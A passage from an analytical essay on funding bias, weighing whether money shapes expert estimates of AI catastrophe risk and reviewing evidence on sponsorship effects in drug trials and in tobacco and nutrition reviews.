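Alexander also thinks the alleged plots "would be incredibly dumb". A company that describes its own product as a possible cause of extinction invites regulation and gives opponents a statement to quote in court. If such warnings sold AI, Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, ought to be issuing them too. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

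But companies are in different positions. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, while alarm about the risk might drive customers from other developers to one with a reputation for caution. Another reader of Grace's post observed that people seldom hold beliefs that are very bad for them financially. The heads of all three leading laboratories talk about the risk, so such talk may hurt them financially less than one would think. The same reader also offered an innocent explanation, that someone who expects AI to transform the world is more likely both to found an AI company and to fear AI.

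The facts about regulation are hard to reconcile with a common plan. Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI, whereas Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. Many experts disputed this. Which firms would bear the greater burden depends on the rule. A flat fee for every developer would burden start-ups most, but a fee on only the most expensive models would not affect a start-up until it tried to catch up with the leaders.

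The argument from stupidity is a good reason to doubt a deliberate plot, but a weaker reason to doubt ordinary bias, which nobody plans. An employee may come to share the view that wins approval at work even if that view is bad for the company's share price.

### A motive for every estimate

A more general weakness of explanations by motive is that one can usually construct a similar explanation for the opposite bias. This point came up in an online discussion of a survey in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, put the risk from AI lower than experts did. One participant thought that safety researchers had a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk, since their job security and status depend on it being high. Another replied that AI developers had an equally good incentive to play it down, since their profits and status depend on people expecting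 AI to be a blessing. One can also tell the same story about nuclear war or climate change by changing only the subject.

Selection could also bias the average estimates of AI safety researchers and forecasters in opposite directions, even if nobody shaded an estimate for money. Perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% become AI safety researchers, which would make that group's average too high. Forecasters who come to think the risk is above 1% may then leave to work on AI safety, which would make the average among the remaining forecasters too low.

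They also disagreed about how strong the incentive is. One thought that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous would find many better careers than AI safety research. That is probably true, but the relevant comparison is between keeping one's job and losing it. A better reply in the same discussion was that people in these organisations have skills other employers want, which makes losing the job less frightening.

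The reversed-sign objection is right that a motive alone doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low, but motives can still matter. In the head-to-head statin trials, results favoured whichever drug the sponsor made, so the sign of the effect changed with the sponsor. Researchers could test for this because they knew who had paid for each trial and could predict which drug the results would favour. A claim that funding biases catastrophe estimates could be tested in the same way if its author named the funder and the expected direction of the bias before looking at the numbers.

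Funders themselves reply that they also pay people who don't share their worry. Levine said that Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy included many "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, said that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. The evidence is more mixed on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, and both organisations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Yet in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic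 risks", though it also promised to value ideological diversity. Someone can be interested in a risk and think it small, but I expect that to be uncommon.

Some people in the field make the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy would refuse to fund several of the field's most alarmed thinkers, including Kokotajlo.

### Selection without persuasion

The dated records are evidence against the simplest explanation, that people became worried after taking the money, but they are consistent with selection by funders. A donor who looks for people who are already worried will have grantees whose worry predates their grants, which is what Alexander found.

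The guests at the 2013 meeting show how this can happen. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which supported OpenAI while Amodei worked there. In 2021 Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, and later said he had invested for the same reason he gave to charity, to make AI safer. Nobody had to change their mind for the money to give some opinions a much larger platform than others.

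Two philosophers, Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, worked out how such choices can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. They drew on the history of medicine and on a formal model. The process needs only scientists who use different methods and a system that rewards merit:

1. Scientists who study the same question use different methods in good faith, and some of the methods tend to give answers that suit a company.
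2. The company funds the scientists who use those methods and otherwise leaves them alone.
3. The extra money lets them run more studies and publish more papers.
4. Universities reward productive scientists with jobs, students and prestige.
5. Newcomers learn the methods of successful scientists, so those methods spread.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fast funding can change a field. Half the scientists use method A and half use method B, and company money doubles the output of those who use A. Each new generation adopts the methods in proportion to the number of published papers that use each. The ratio of A users to B users starts at 1 to 1, then becomes 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1. After three generations, eight in nine scientists use A, although none switched methods or misreported a result.

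Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply the idea to research on technology companies. They add that a company can benefit even if the scientists it chooses only persuade regulators that the question is still controversial. In estimates of catastrophic risk, the counterpart of a research method might be a habit of reasoning from past disasters, or from arguments about how a superintelligent machine would behave. Merit is harder to judge here than in medicine because nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so prestige may depend even more on who has the money to hire and publish.

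### How far selection can move an average

Suppose that experts' estimates of the probability of some catastrophe follow a normal distribution in log-odds, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 1.5. About two-thirds of the experts then give a probability between 1% and 19%. Suppose also that a funder supports only the most worried fifth, those above roughly 16%, and that the public hears only from them.

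The log-odds of 5% are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. In any normal distribution the top fifth lies on average 1.40 standard deviations above the middle, so the average log-odds of the funded group are

−2.94 + 1.40 × 1.5 = −0.84

which corresponds to a probability of about 30%. The odds are eight times those of the median expert, and every estimate is exactly what it would have been without the funder.

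A funder who preferred reassurance could support the least worried fifth instead, and the public would hear about 0.6%. How far either funder can move the average depends on how much the experts disagree to begin with:

| Standard deviation in log-odds | Most worried fifth | Least worried fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 0.6% |

Experts tend to agree more when they have good data, which leaves a funder fewer differing views to choose from. Where data are scarce, as they are for extinction, opinions can stay far apart, and a funder's choice of which experts to support can have a larger effect.

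The example also helps judge the reply that funders support people who disagree with them. If half the grants went to the most worried fifth and the other half to experts picked at random, the average would fall from 30% to about 13%, a large improvement but still well above 5%.

None of these figures measures the true probability. The 5% is only the middle of expert opinion, and the whole profession could be wrong. If the most worried fifth are worried because they have studied the problem longest, 30% may be the better estimate, and the funder has done the public a service by making it heard. If they are merely more anxious than their colleagues, 5% may be better.

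If the most worried fifth chose to work on the risk without a funder, and everyone else wrote about other things, the public would still hear 30%. A gap between the people who write about a catastrophe and the rest of their profession therefore does not prove that money caused it. Distinguishing selection from a change of mind requires experiments that randomly assign who works for whom.

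## Drug and device trials: where the sponsor's influence enters

The causes of the funding effect are easier to work out in drug trials than in most other fields. Sponsors are not assigned to trials at random, but there are thousands of trials, their reports usually name the funder, and different sponsors sometimes test the same two drugs against each other.

The usual reference on industry sponsorship of drug and device studies is a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a current guideline for trial protocols, still relies on it. The review covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. According to Sismondo, those papers draw on more than 8,000 trials. The risk ratios below compare the sponsored studies with the rest.

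| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Only four papers covered harms, too few to show whether sponsors play down side effects. Cochrane's summary calls the harms results "similar", but the confidence interval allows for sponsored studies being anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable harms results.

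Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps patients and investigators from knowing who got which treatment. Cochrane found no difference in how studies randomised patients, concealed the next assignment, followed patients up or selectively reported outcomes. An earlier review by Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found that sponsored studies had about four times the odds of an outcome that suited the sponsor, yet none of the 13 studies that examined methods found company research to be of poorer quality.

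If sponsors influence results, they mostly do so through choices that a standard check of methods doesn't cover, such as which drugs to compare or which trials to publish. Cochrane's summary says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but the version its reviewers published in a medical journal in 2018 says only that sponsored studies "have" them. The journal's wording is safer because the trials often differed in other ways besides who paid for them.

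### Better drugs and weaker rivals

Krimsky's innocent explanation, that companies drop weak drugs before a clinical trial, is plausible because a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Public funders also often have different goals for a trial, as Kartal Allen (2026) reports for cancer research in *Industry and federally backed cancer trials diverge in goals, analysis finds*. Differences like these could fully explain a higher success rate for companies.

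The less innocent explanation is that companies choose to test their drugs against weak alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug helps 50% of patients, the best existing drug helps 48% and a placebo helps 35%. The new drug beats the placebo by 15 percentage points but the existing drug by only 2. A trial against either would be accurate, but a doctor choosing between the two drugs needs the trial that compares them.

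A sponsor may test its drug against a weak comparator because a stronger one is too expensive or hard to obtain. PLOS's *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* describes tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart condition that costs more than a quarter of a million dollars a year in the United States. Its manufacturers have not been supplying it for trials of possible competitors. Researchers at Germany's health technology agency estimated that buying it for a medium-sized trial there would add €40 million a year. Some developers therefore test their new drugs against a placebo, in countries where patients can't get tafamidis anyway. This can happen without anyone wanting a flattering result, but doctors still don't find out which drug is better.

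Sponsors can also choose which patients to study. In 1996 a meta-analysis with no company funding concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Both findings could be correct. Critics objected that the patients in the Pfizer-backed trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates didn't claim it worked for such patients.

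### The same drugs under different sponsors

To separate these explanations, Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors.

Her opening example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Seventeen double-blind trials compared it with Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling drug. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

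The contrast is striking, but it rests on three trials. Three trials picked at random from the 17 would include at most one win for Effexor about 12% of the time. The case for a general effect depends on making the same comparison for many pairs of drugs.

Oostrom began with two large meta-analyses, which were based on searches for every double-blind trial of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics. Her main analysis uses 509 published trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). For antidepressants, efficacy is the share of patients whose depression score falls by at least half, usually after eight weeks. For antipsychotics, it is the average improvement on a symptom scale. She rescaled both measures to a standard deviation of 1 and compared each arm with the placebo arm or, if there was none, the least effective arm. An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker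 or marketer paid for the trial, employed one of its authors or appeared in an author's list of interests.

The model is roughly:

efficacy = β × sponsored + a constant for each drug in each pair + controls + error

The constant ensures that Effexor in a trial against Prozac is compared only with Effexor in other trials against Prozac. β then measures the difference that the drug maker's involvement makes.

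Oostrom estimates that sponsorship by a drug's maker raises the drug's measured efficacy by 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.27. The average arm had an efficacy of 0.35, so a sponsored drug appears about 50% more effective. It is also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, from a base of 39%. In the raw figures for head-to-head antidepressant trials, the share of patients who responded to a drug was about 5 points higher than for its rival when the drug was sponsored, and about 2 points lower when the same drug was not.

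Oostrom also varied what she held constant and which trials she included:

| Comparison | Sponsorship effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Any drug against any comparator | 0.38 |
| Same drug, any comparator | 0.18 |
| Same drug, same comparator (main estimate) | 0.17 |
| As main, only pairs where every trial had company money | 0.25 |
| As main, only trials after the drugs' approval | 0.15 |
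| As main, arms weighted by number of patients | 0.10 |
| As main, without trials from before 1991 | 0.10 |
| As main, antipsychotics only | 0.09 |

Companies test more effective drugs than governments and academics do, which explains a good part of the raw gap between sponsored and unsponsored results without any bias by the sponsor. The effect of sponsorship falls by more than half once the drug is held constant. Some of that fall is an artefact, because nobody sponsors a placebo and so all the placebo arms are counted as unsponsored.

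As critics allege, sponsored trials also used weaker comparators. For a given drug, the comparators were 0.13 standard deviations weaker. But holding the comparator constant as well as the drug lowers the estimated gap only from 0.18 to 0.17, so the choice of comparator seems to explain little of the average gap in these trials.

The effect is larger between rival companies' trials (0.25) than between company and non-company trials (0.16), though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure the difference is real. A larger effect between rivals fits the pattern in the statin trials, since rivals want opposite results, whereas a university has no particular reason to favor either drug.

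I would treat 0.17 as towards the high end. It falls to 0.10 if you give larger trials more weight or leave out the oldest trials, and for antipsychotics alone it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some individual comparisons also have very uneven numbers of trial arms. Paroxetine beat a placebo by 16 points in sponsored trials and by only 2 points without sponsorship, but the first figure comes from 29 arms and the second from just one.

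Luck could also explain part of the effect. A drug is more likely to win approval if its early trials happen to go unusually well, and companies run most of the early trials. Later trials would then show worse results no matter who paid for them. One way to test this is to restrict the analysis to trials run after approval, and most of the effect remains.

### Design or publication

Even when trials compare the same two drugs, a sponsor could improve its results through its choice of dose, patients or trial length. Oostrom found few such differences. Among trials of the same pair, sponsored ones took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but they were otherwise similar in size, length, dose, severity of illness and dropout rate. Controlling for all the trial and patient characteristics reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.16.

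She then asked whether sponsors chose the conditions that suited their own drugs. She estimated how well each drug did under different conditions, such as with sicker patients or at a higher dose, and used this to predict the result of every trial from its characteristics alone. If sponsors were picking favourable conditions, their drugs should have had better predicted results, but the predicted advantage was only 4% of the sponsorship effect, with an interval from −38% to 45%. Trial design could therefore account for nearly half the effect, or even work against the sponsor. She also could not observe everything that matters, such as how closely doctors monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

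The evidence for publication bias is better. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored arms, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication, compared with 3 points among unsponsored arms, which is not distinguishable from zero. In the unpublished trials that had not been preregistered, a drug did about 0.18 standard deviations worse with its maker's involvement than without it, the reverse of the usual sponsorship effect. This is what one would expect if companies had left their disappointing trials unpublished.

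Withholding alone can produce an effect of the right size. Suppose two drugs are equally good, half of all patients respond to either, and each trial gives 100 patients each drug. The measured gap between them will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. If a company runs four such trials and publishes only the one that most favours its own drug, it will report an average lead of about 7 points, because the largest of four draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the middle. The actual sponsorship effect in the head-to-head antidepressant trials was 6.6 points. The drugs in this example are identical and every trial is honest.

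How many trials are missing in reality is hard to know. Oostrom took the 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010 and that met her criteria, and found results for only 23% of them in her data. That suggests about four trials for every one she could see. She then recalculated the sponsorship effect under three assumptions:

- Including each of the 77 unpublished trials once reduces it by 20%.
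- Counting each of them as four trials reduces it by about 50%.
- Assuming that the whole body of trials is four times as large as it looks, and that every missing trial resembles the 77, reduces it by about 90%.

The often-repeated claim that publication bias explains most of the effect depends on the last assumption, under which each known unpublished trial stands in for 19. Those 77 trials are known because someone released them or a regulator held a copy, and trials that remain hidden may differ. Some registered trials may never have finished. Only the 20% figure comes from trials whose results anyone has seen. Publication bias is still the best-supported explanation, but its share could be well below 90%.

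### After preregistration

From July 2005 a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A company can still withhold the results of a registered trial, but it can no longer hide that the trial existed. If withholding results produces the sponsorship effect, the effect should have shrunk after this rule.

Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations for trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 for later ones. The estimate is almost exactly zero for preregistered trials and 0.19 for the rest. However, only 12% of the arms in her sample came from preregistered trials, and the difference between the two groups is significant only at the 10% level.

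The timing fits preregistration but doesn't show that it was the cause, because other things changed in the same years. A 2007 law required many American trials to report their results, although estimated compliance was below half, and attitudes to transparency were shifting generally. The figure for the earlier period also depends partly on very old trials, which had much larger effects.

When an earlier version of the review came out in 2012, Joel Lexchin, one of Cochrane's reviewers, told CMAJ that the reforms of the previous decade, including trial registries, "haven't made any difference". Oostrom's figures suggest otherwise, at least for psychiatric drugs. Her method is better suited to the question because she compared the same pairs of drugs before and after the change. A review of all sponsored trials could miss an improvement if companies were also testing better drugs or choosing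 weaker comparators.

### Evidence from other fields

Across medicine, the effect looks smaller than it does in psychiatry. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled studies covering 2,725 trials. These studies compared trials within the same meta-analysis, so that commercial and non-commercial trials addressed similar questions. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a figure below 1 means that commercial trials reported larger benefits. The overall figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no effect.

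In a planned subgroup analysis, the ratio was 1.06 among studies that classified trials only by whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (interval 0.79 to 0.97) among those that classified them by whether the company could influence the trial. If a treatment really cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a ratio of 0.88 would make the cut look like 30%. This evidence suggests that the funder's ability to influence the design, analysis or report matters more than the source of the money. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that researchers state exactly what the funder did, and gives as one example a trial in which Merck's role extended from the study design to the writing of the report.

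The same group has assembled a larger database of 4,936 trials. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* gives preliminary figures from about a fifth of it, with a ratio of 0.90 for commercial funding itself (interval 0.84 to 0.96). This doesn't fit well with the 1.06. About a third of the trials in the database didn't report who paid, which makes any estimate less certain.

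Two reviews found no statistically significant effect. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth removal. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 trials in hand surgery. Rufato and colleagues took their result to suggest that sponsored and unsponsored trials are comparably reliable.

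Their counts don't support that much confidence. In the dental trials, 111 of 127 sponsored trials (87%) had a significant result for pain, against 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%). The risk ratio is 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.28, which just includes Cochrane's 1.27. In hand surgery, the main outcome was favourable in 15 of 32 industry-funded trials and 38 of 102 unfunded ones. That risk ratio is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's, but the interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. Neither study is good evidence for or against a funding effect.

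The dental trials also show why a raw gap needn't mean bias. The median sponsored trial had 199 patients, and the median unsponsored trial had 60. A placebo was used in 88% of the sponsored trials and 58% of the others. Large trials against a placebo are more likely to find a statistically significant effect, whoever pays for them.

Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, rejects the idea of a distinct funding bias. He uses a definition from Cochrane's methods, under which a feature of a trial is a source of bias only if somebody can describe how it distorts the results and show that it does. He thinks nobody has done this for industry money, and adds that companies follow transparency rules at least as well as publicly funded researchers do. Oostrom's evidence on unpublished trials largely meets his demand for a mechanism. It also partly supports him,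 because the mechanism it points to is ordinary publication bias, which companies have a stronger motive to produce.

It's unclear whether more money produces a larger effect. PLOS cites a 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues, who found no study that adequately tested whether the size of a payment matters. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs with more prescriptions, but this could mean either that companies try harder to influence trials when more money is at stake or that favorable trial results increase prescriptions.

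### What a withheld estimate would be

If sponsors influence the record mainly by withholding trials, a reader can detect the problem only by knowing what other trials the sponsor ran. Studying a published trial more carefully won't help, because that trial may be faultless. For estimates of catastrophic risk, it is less obvious what the equivalent of a withheld trial would be.

A foundation might commission five forecasts and publicise two. A company might survey its own staff about the chance of a disaster and not release the answers. A researcher who gets an unwelcome estimate might write about something else.

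One analyst can also produce many estimates and publish only one. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of three steps, and a reasonable person could put each at either 20% or 40%. The eight possible combinations range from 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. An analyst who tries several combinations and reports the one that looks most sensible has left the others unpublished, perhaps without noticing. Which one looks most sensible may depend on what colleagues and funders expect.

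Withheld estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to count than missing trials. A trial involves patients, doctors and usually a regulator, and since 2005 it has often had an entry in a public register. Oostrom used these entries to find that results were missing for about three-quarters of the registered antidepressant trials. Someone may estimate the probability of extinction in an afternoon and leave no record. Nobody can repeat her calculation for these forecasts without knowing how many were made, and the fact that no withheld estimates are known is weak evidence that none exist.

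Withholding an estimate can also do less damage than withholding a trial. An unpublished trial contains observations of patients that nobody else has, whereas an unpublished forecast may rest on arguments and evidence that everyone has already seen. Hiding such a forecast misleads people about what experts think but conceals none of the underlying evidence. This matters little to a specialist who can assess the arguments directly, but it could seriously mislead a minister who relies on the average expert opinion. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* similarly argues that, in research generally, the non-experts who use and pass on results are unlikely to know enough to correct for what is missing.

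AI companies' unpublished safety tests are much closer to unpublished drug trials, because they record how a system behaved and the company can see the result before deciding whether to publish it.

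## Tobacco and nutrition: how funding changes the reading of evidence

People who review published studies don't design trials or hold patient data they could hide, and others can check their interpretations against the same studies. If company-funded reviewers still reach different conclusions from other reviewers, the difference must come from who writes the reviews, which studies they choose or how they interpret them. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe are in a similar position. The starkest example of such a difference is in reviews of passive smoking, the breathing of other people's tobacco smoke.

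### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California tried to find out why reviews of the health effects of passive smoking disagreed. They collected 106 reviews, published between 1980 and 1995, from two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. They recorded whether each review concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. They could not determine this from the reviews alone, because three-quarters did not say who had funded them, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998).

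| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| Not affiliated | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

The ratio of the two proportions is

(29/31) / (10/75) = 0.935 / 0.133 = 7.0

and the odds ratio is

(29/2) / (10/65) = 14.5 / 0.154 = 94

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for the quality of each review, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it was published. The adjusted odds ratio was 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide partly because only two affiliated reviews concluded that passive smoking is harmful. None of the other factors predicted a review's conclusion.

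The BMJ reported that a review by authors affiliated with the tobacco industry was "88 times more likely" to find no harm. That figure is impossible because 13% of the other reviews found no harm, so the ratio could not have exceeded 7.5 even if every affiliated review had done so.

Bero later made a similar mistake with the comparison reversed, writing in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding than reviews finding harm. By the same counts, 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm had industry-affiliated authors (74%), against 2 of the other 67 (3%), a ratio of about 25. The figure of 90 is an odds ratio, which, unlike a ratio of proportions, is the same whether the reviews are grouped by conclusion or by affiliation.

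A ratio of seven is still very large compared with Cochrane's figure of 1.34 for conclusions in drug and device studies. Bero had research grants from the American Cancer Society, which opposes smoking, but the reviews are public, so anyone can repeat the counts.

The industry's explanation was publication bias in favour of studies that found harm, rather than funding. Bero rejects this because about 20% of the published peer-reviewed articles had statistically non-significant findings, although such results took about two years longer to appear. Her evidence weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because some null results may never have been published, and a two-year delay would itself bias the literature towards harm at any given date. But unaffiliated reviewers could also have allowed for missing studies, and only 10 of 75 found no harm.

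### Choosing the scientists and the questions

Funders could have produced the pattern in Barnes and Bero's table just by choosing scientists who already doubted the danger. Under Barnes and Bero's definition, such a scientist would count as affiliated with the industry after accepting one invitation to an industry symposium. The companies' internal documents, which US lawsuits made public in the 1990s, contain evidence of this selection and also of changed conclusions.

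From early on, the tobacco industry planned to promote scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded tobacco executives in the early 1950s that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the body that became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a board of respected scientific advisers, but from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of its funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 it awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that some special projects were designed to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry.

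The companies also chose topics. In 1988 three of them founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which made two kinds of grant. Outside scientists reviewed most of the projects, while a board of tobacco executives approved the rest. Bero reports what each kind of grant paid for between 1989 and 1993:

| Who reviewed the projects | Money awarded | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists | $11.2m | 70% on pollutants other than tobacco smoke |
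| Tobacco executives | $4.0m | Almost two-thirds on second-hand smoke |

Most of the projects the executives approved measured how much smoke people breathed in, rather than whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the industry wanted figures to support its claim that exposure was too low to do harm. Bero is inferring the motive, but data from three of these projects did appear in government hearings on smoking restrictions.

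Research on other causes of illness could also help the tobacco industry. Law firms that represented tobacco companies paid for work on genes, stress and low-protein diets. According to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, Philip Morris cited studies in the 1990s that linked children's breathing problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers, and the Center for Indoor Air Research funded asthma projects along the same lines. Damp homes may well be bad for children, but a literature full of papers on damp can make smoke look like a minor cause, even if every paper is sound.

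Philip Morris also tried to change the rules for judging evidence. Its proposed standards of "good epidemiological practice" would have had European officials disregard any relative risk below 2, meaning anything that less than doubled the chance of disease. A large European study published in 1998 found that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, a relative risk of 1.16. Under the proposed rule, officials would have disregarded that finding, however many people the researchers had studied. Caution about small relative risks is sensible, because hidden differences between groups can easily produce them. But a fixed cut-off rules them out before anyone looks at the data. Similarly, someone who accepted only past events as evidence would be committed in advance to a near-zero estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI.

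The industry also used symposia to present its reading of the evidence. Tobacco companies or their affiliates sponsored six of the eleven passive smoking symposia whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. Bero and colleagues compared the articles from all eleven with a random sample of journal articles on the subject. Of the symposium articles, 41% were reviews and 46% agreed with the industry's position, compared with 10% and 20% of the journal articles. None of the symposia used peer review. Because organisers choose the speakers, these figures again fit the selection of speakers who already agreed with the industry at least as well as they fit funding changing speakers' views.

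### A conclusion that changed

The best evidence that a company changed a reviewer's conclusion comes from a review of sudden infant death syndrome. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares two drafts of the review with the published version. In 1997 Philip Morris commissioned a consultant, Frank Sullivan, to review all possible risk factors. His first draft, written with Susan Barlow, concluded that smoking during pregnancy and smoke in the home after birth were each independent risk factors.

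Philip Morris executives sent Sullivan comments and met him. The final draft stressed smoking in pregnancy and called the effects of smoke after birth "less well established". To support the change, it added an earlier review, also funded by the industry, and a 1999 study that had found no link but was too small to be reliable. It also criticised a government report that had found smoke after birth to be a cause. The review, published in 2001, acknowledged the company's funding but not the executives' part in preparing it. Other medical papers had cited it at least 19 times by 2004.

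This is only one review, and comments from a knowledgeable critic can improve a draft. Sullivan may have found some of the company's points convincing. But the company had a lot to lose if parents and officials worried about smoke around babies, and readers had no way of knowing that the conclusion had changed. Weighting already published studies differently was enough to change the review's message, without anyone falsifying anything.

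### Drinks and sweeteners

The sugar industry began funding research before the tobacco industry did. It set up the Sugar Research Foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco industry's new research committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts. It is much less clear whether food industry funding has had an effect on research conclusions comparable to that of tobacco funding.

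*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. Two coders judged the conclusions without knowing the sponsors, and another classified the sponsors without knowing the conclusions. Yank and colleagues' study of blood-pressure drugs lacked this safeguard. Lesser and colleagues also allowed for competition between products, so if a dairy organisation paid for a study of soft drinks, an unfavourable conclusion about soft drinks counted as favourable to the sponsor.

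The main comparison used 24 articles with only industry funding and 52 with none. The odds ratio for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion was 7.61, with an interval from 1.27 to 45.73. Lesser and colleagues described their finding as "four to eight times more likely", which confuses odds with probability, the same mistake as in the passive smoking case but on a smaller scale. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, correctly wrote of odds. Among the experiments, none of the 16 with only industry funding had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 with no industry funding. The shares without an unfavourable conclusion were therefore 100% and 63%, a ratio of 1.6.

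Most of these articles reported new research, so they are weaker evidence about how people interpret existing studies. Only 19% of the reviews in the sample named a funder. Every article funded only by industry concerned a product in which the sponsor had a commercial stake, so companies may have influenced the conclusions mostly by choosing what to study.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, come closer to the passive smoking study because they looked only at reviews. They found 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain, with 18 conclusions between them. Five of the six conclusions from authors with food-industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, against two of the twelve from other authors. The risk ratio is 5.0, with an interval from 1.29 to 19.34. (The odds ratio would be 25.)

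The reviews disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough to say that sugary drinks cause weight gain, though none found that the drinks help people stay slim. Two of them reached very different conclusions from similar estimates. Forshee and colleagues (2008), who had ties to the American Beverage Association, estimated that each extra serving raised children's body mass index by 0.03, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07, and called the association near zero. Malik and colleagues (2013), who had no industry ties, estimated a rise of 0.06 in cohort studies of children, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.10, and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. For a child 1.4 metres tall, the gap between the two estimates is about 60 grams. Malik and colleagues had more studies, so the two reviews did not draw on exactly the same evidence.

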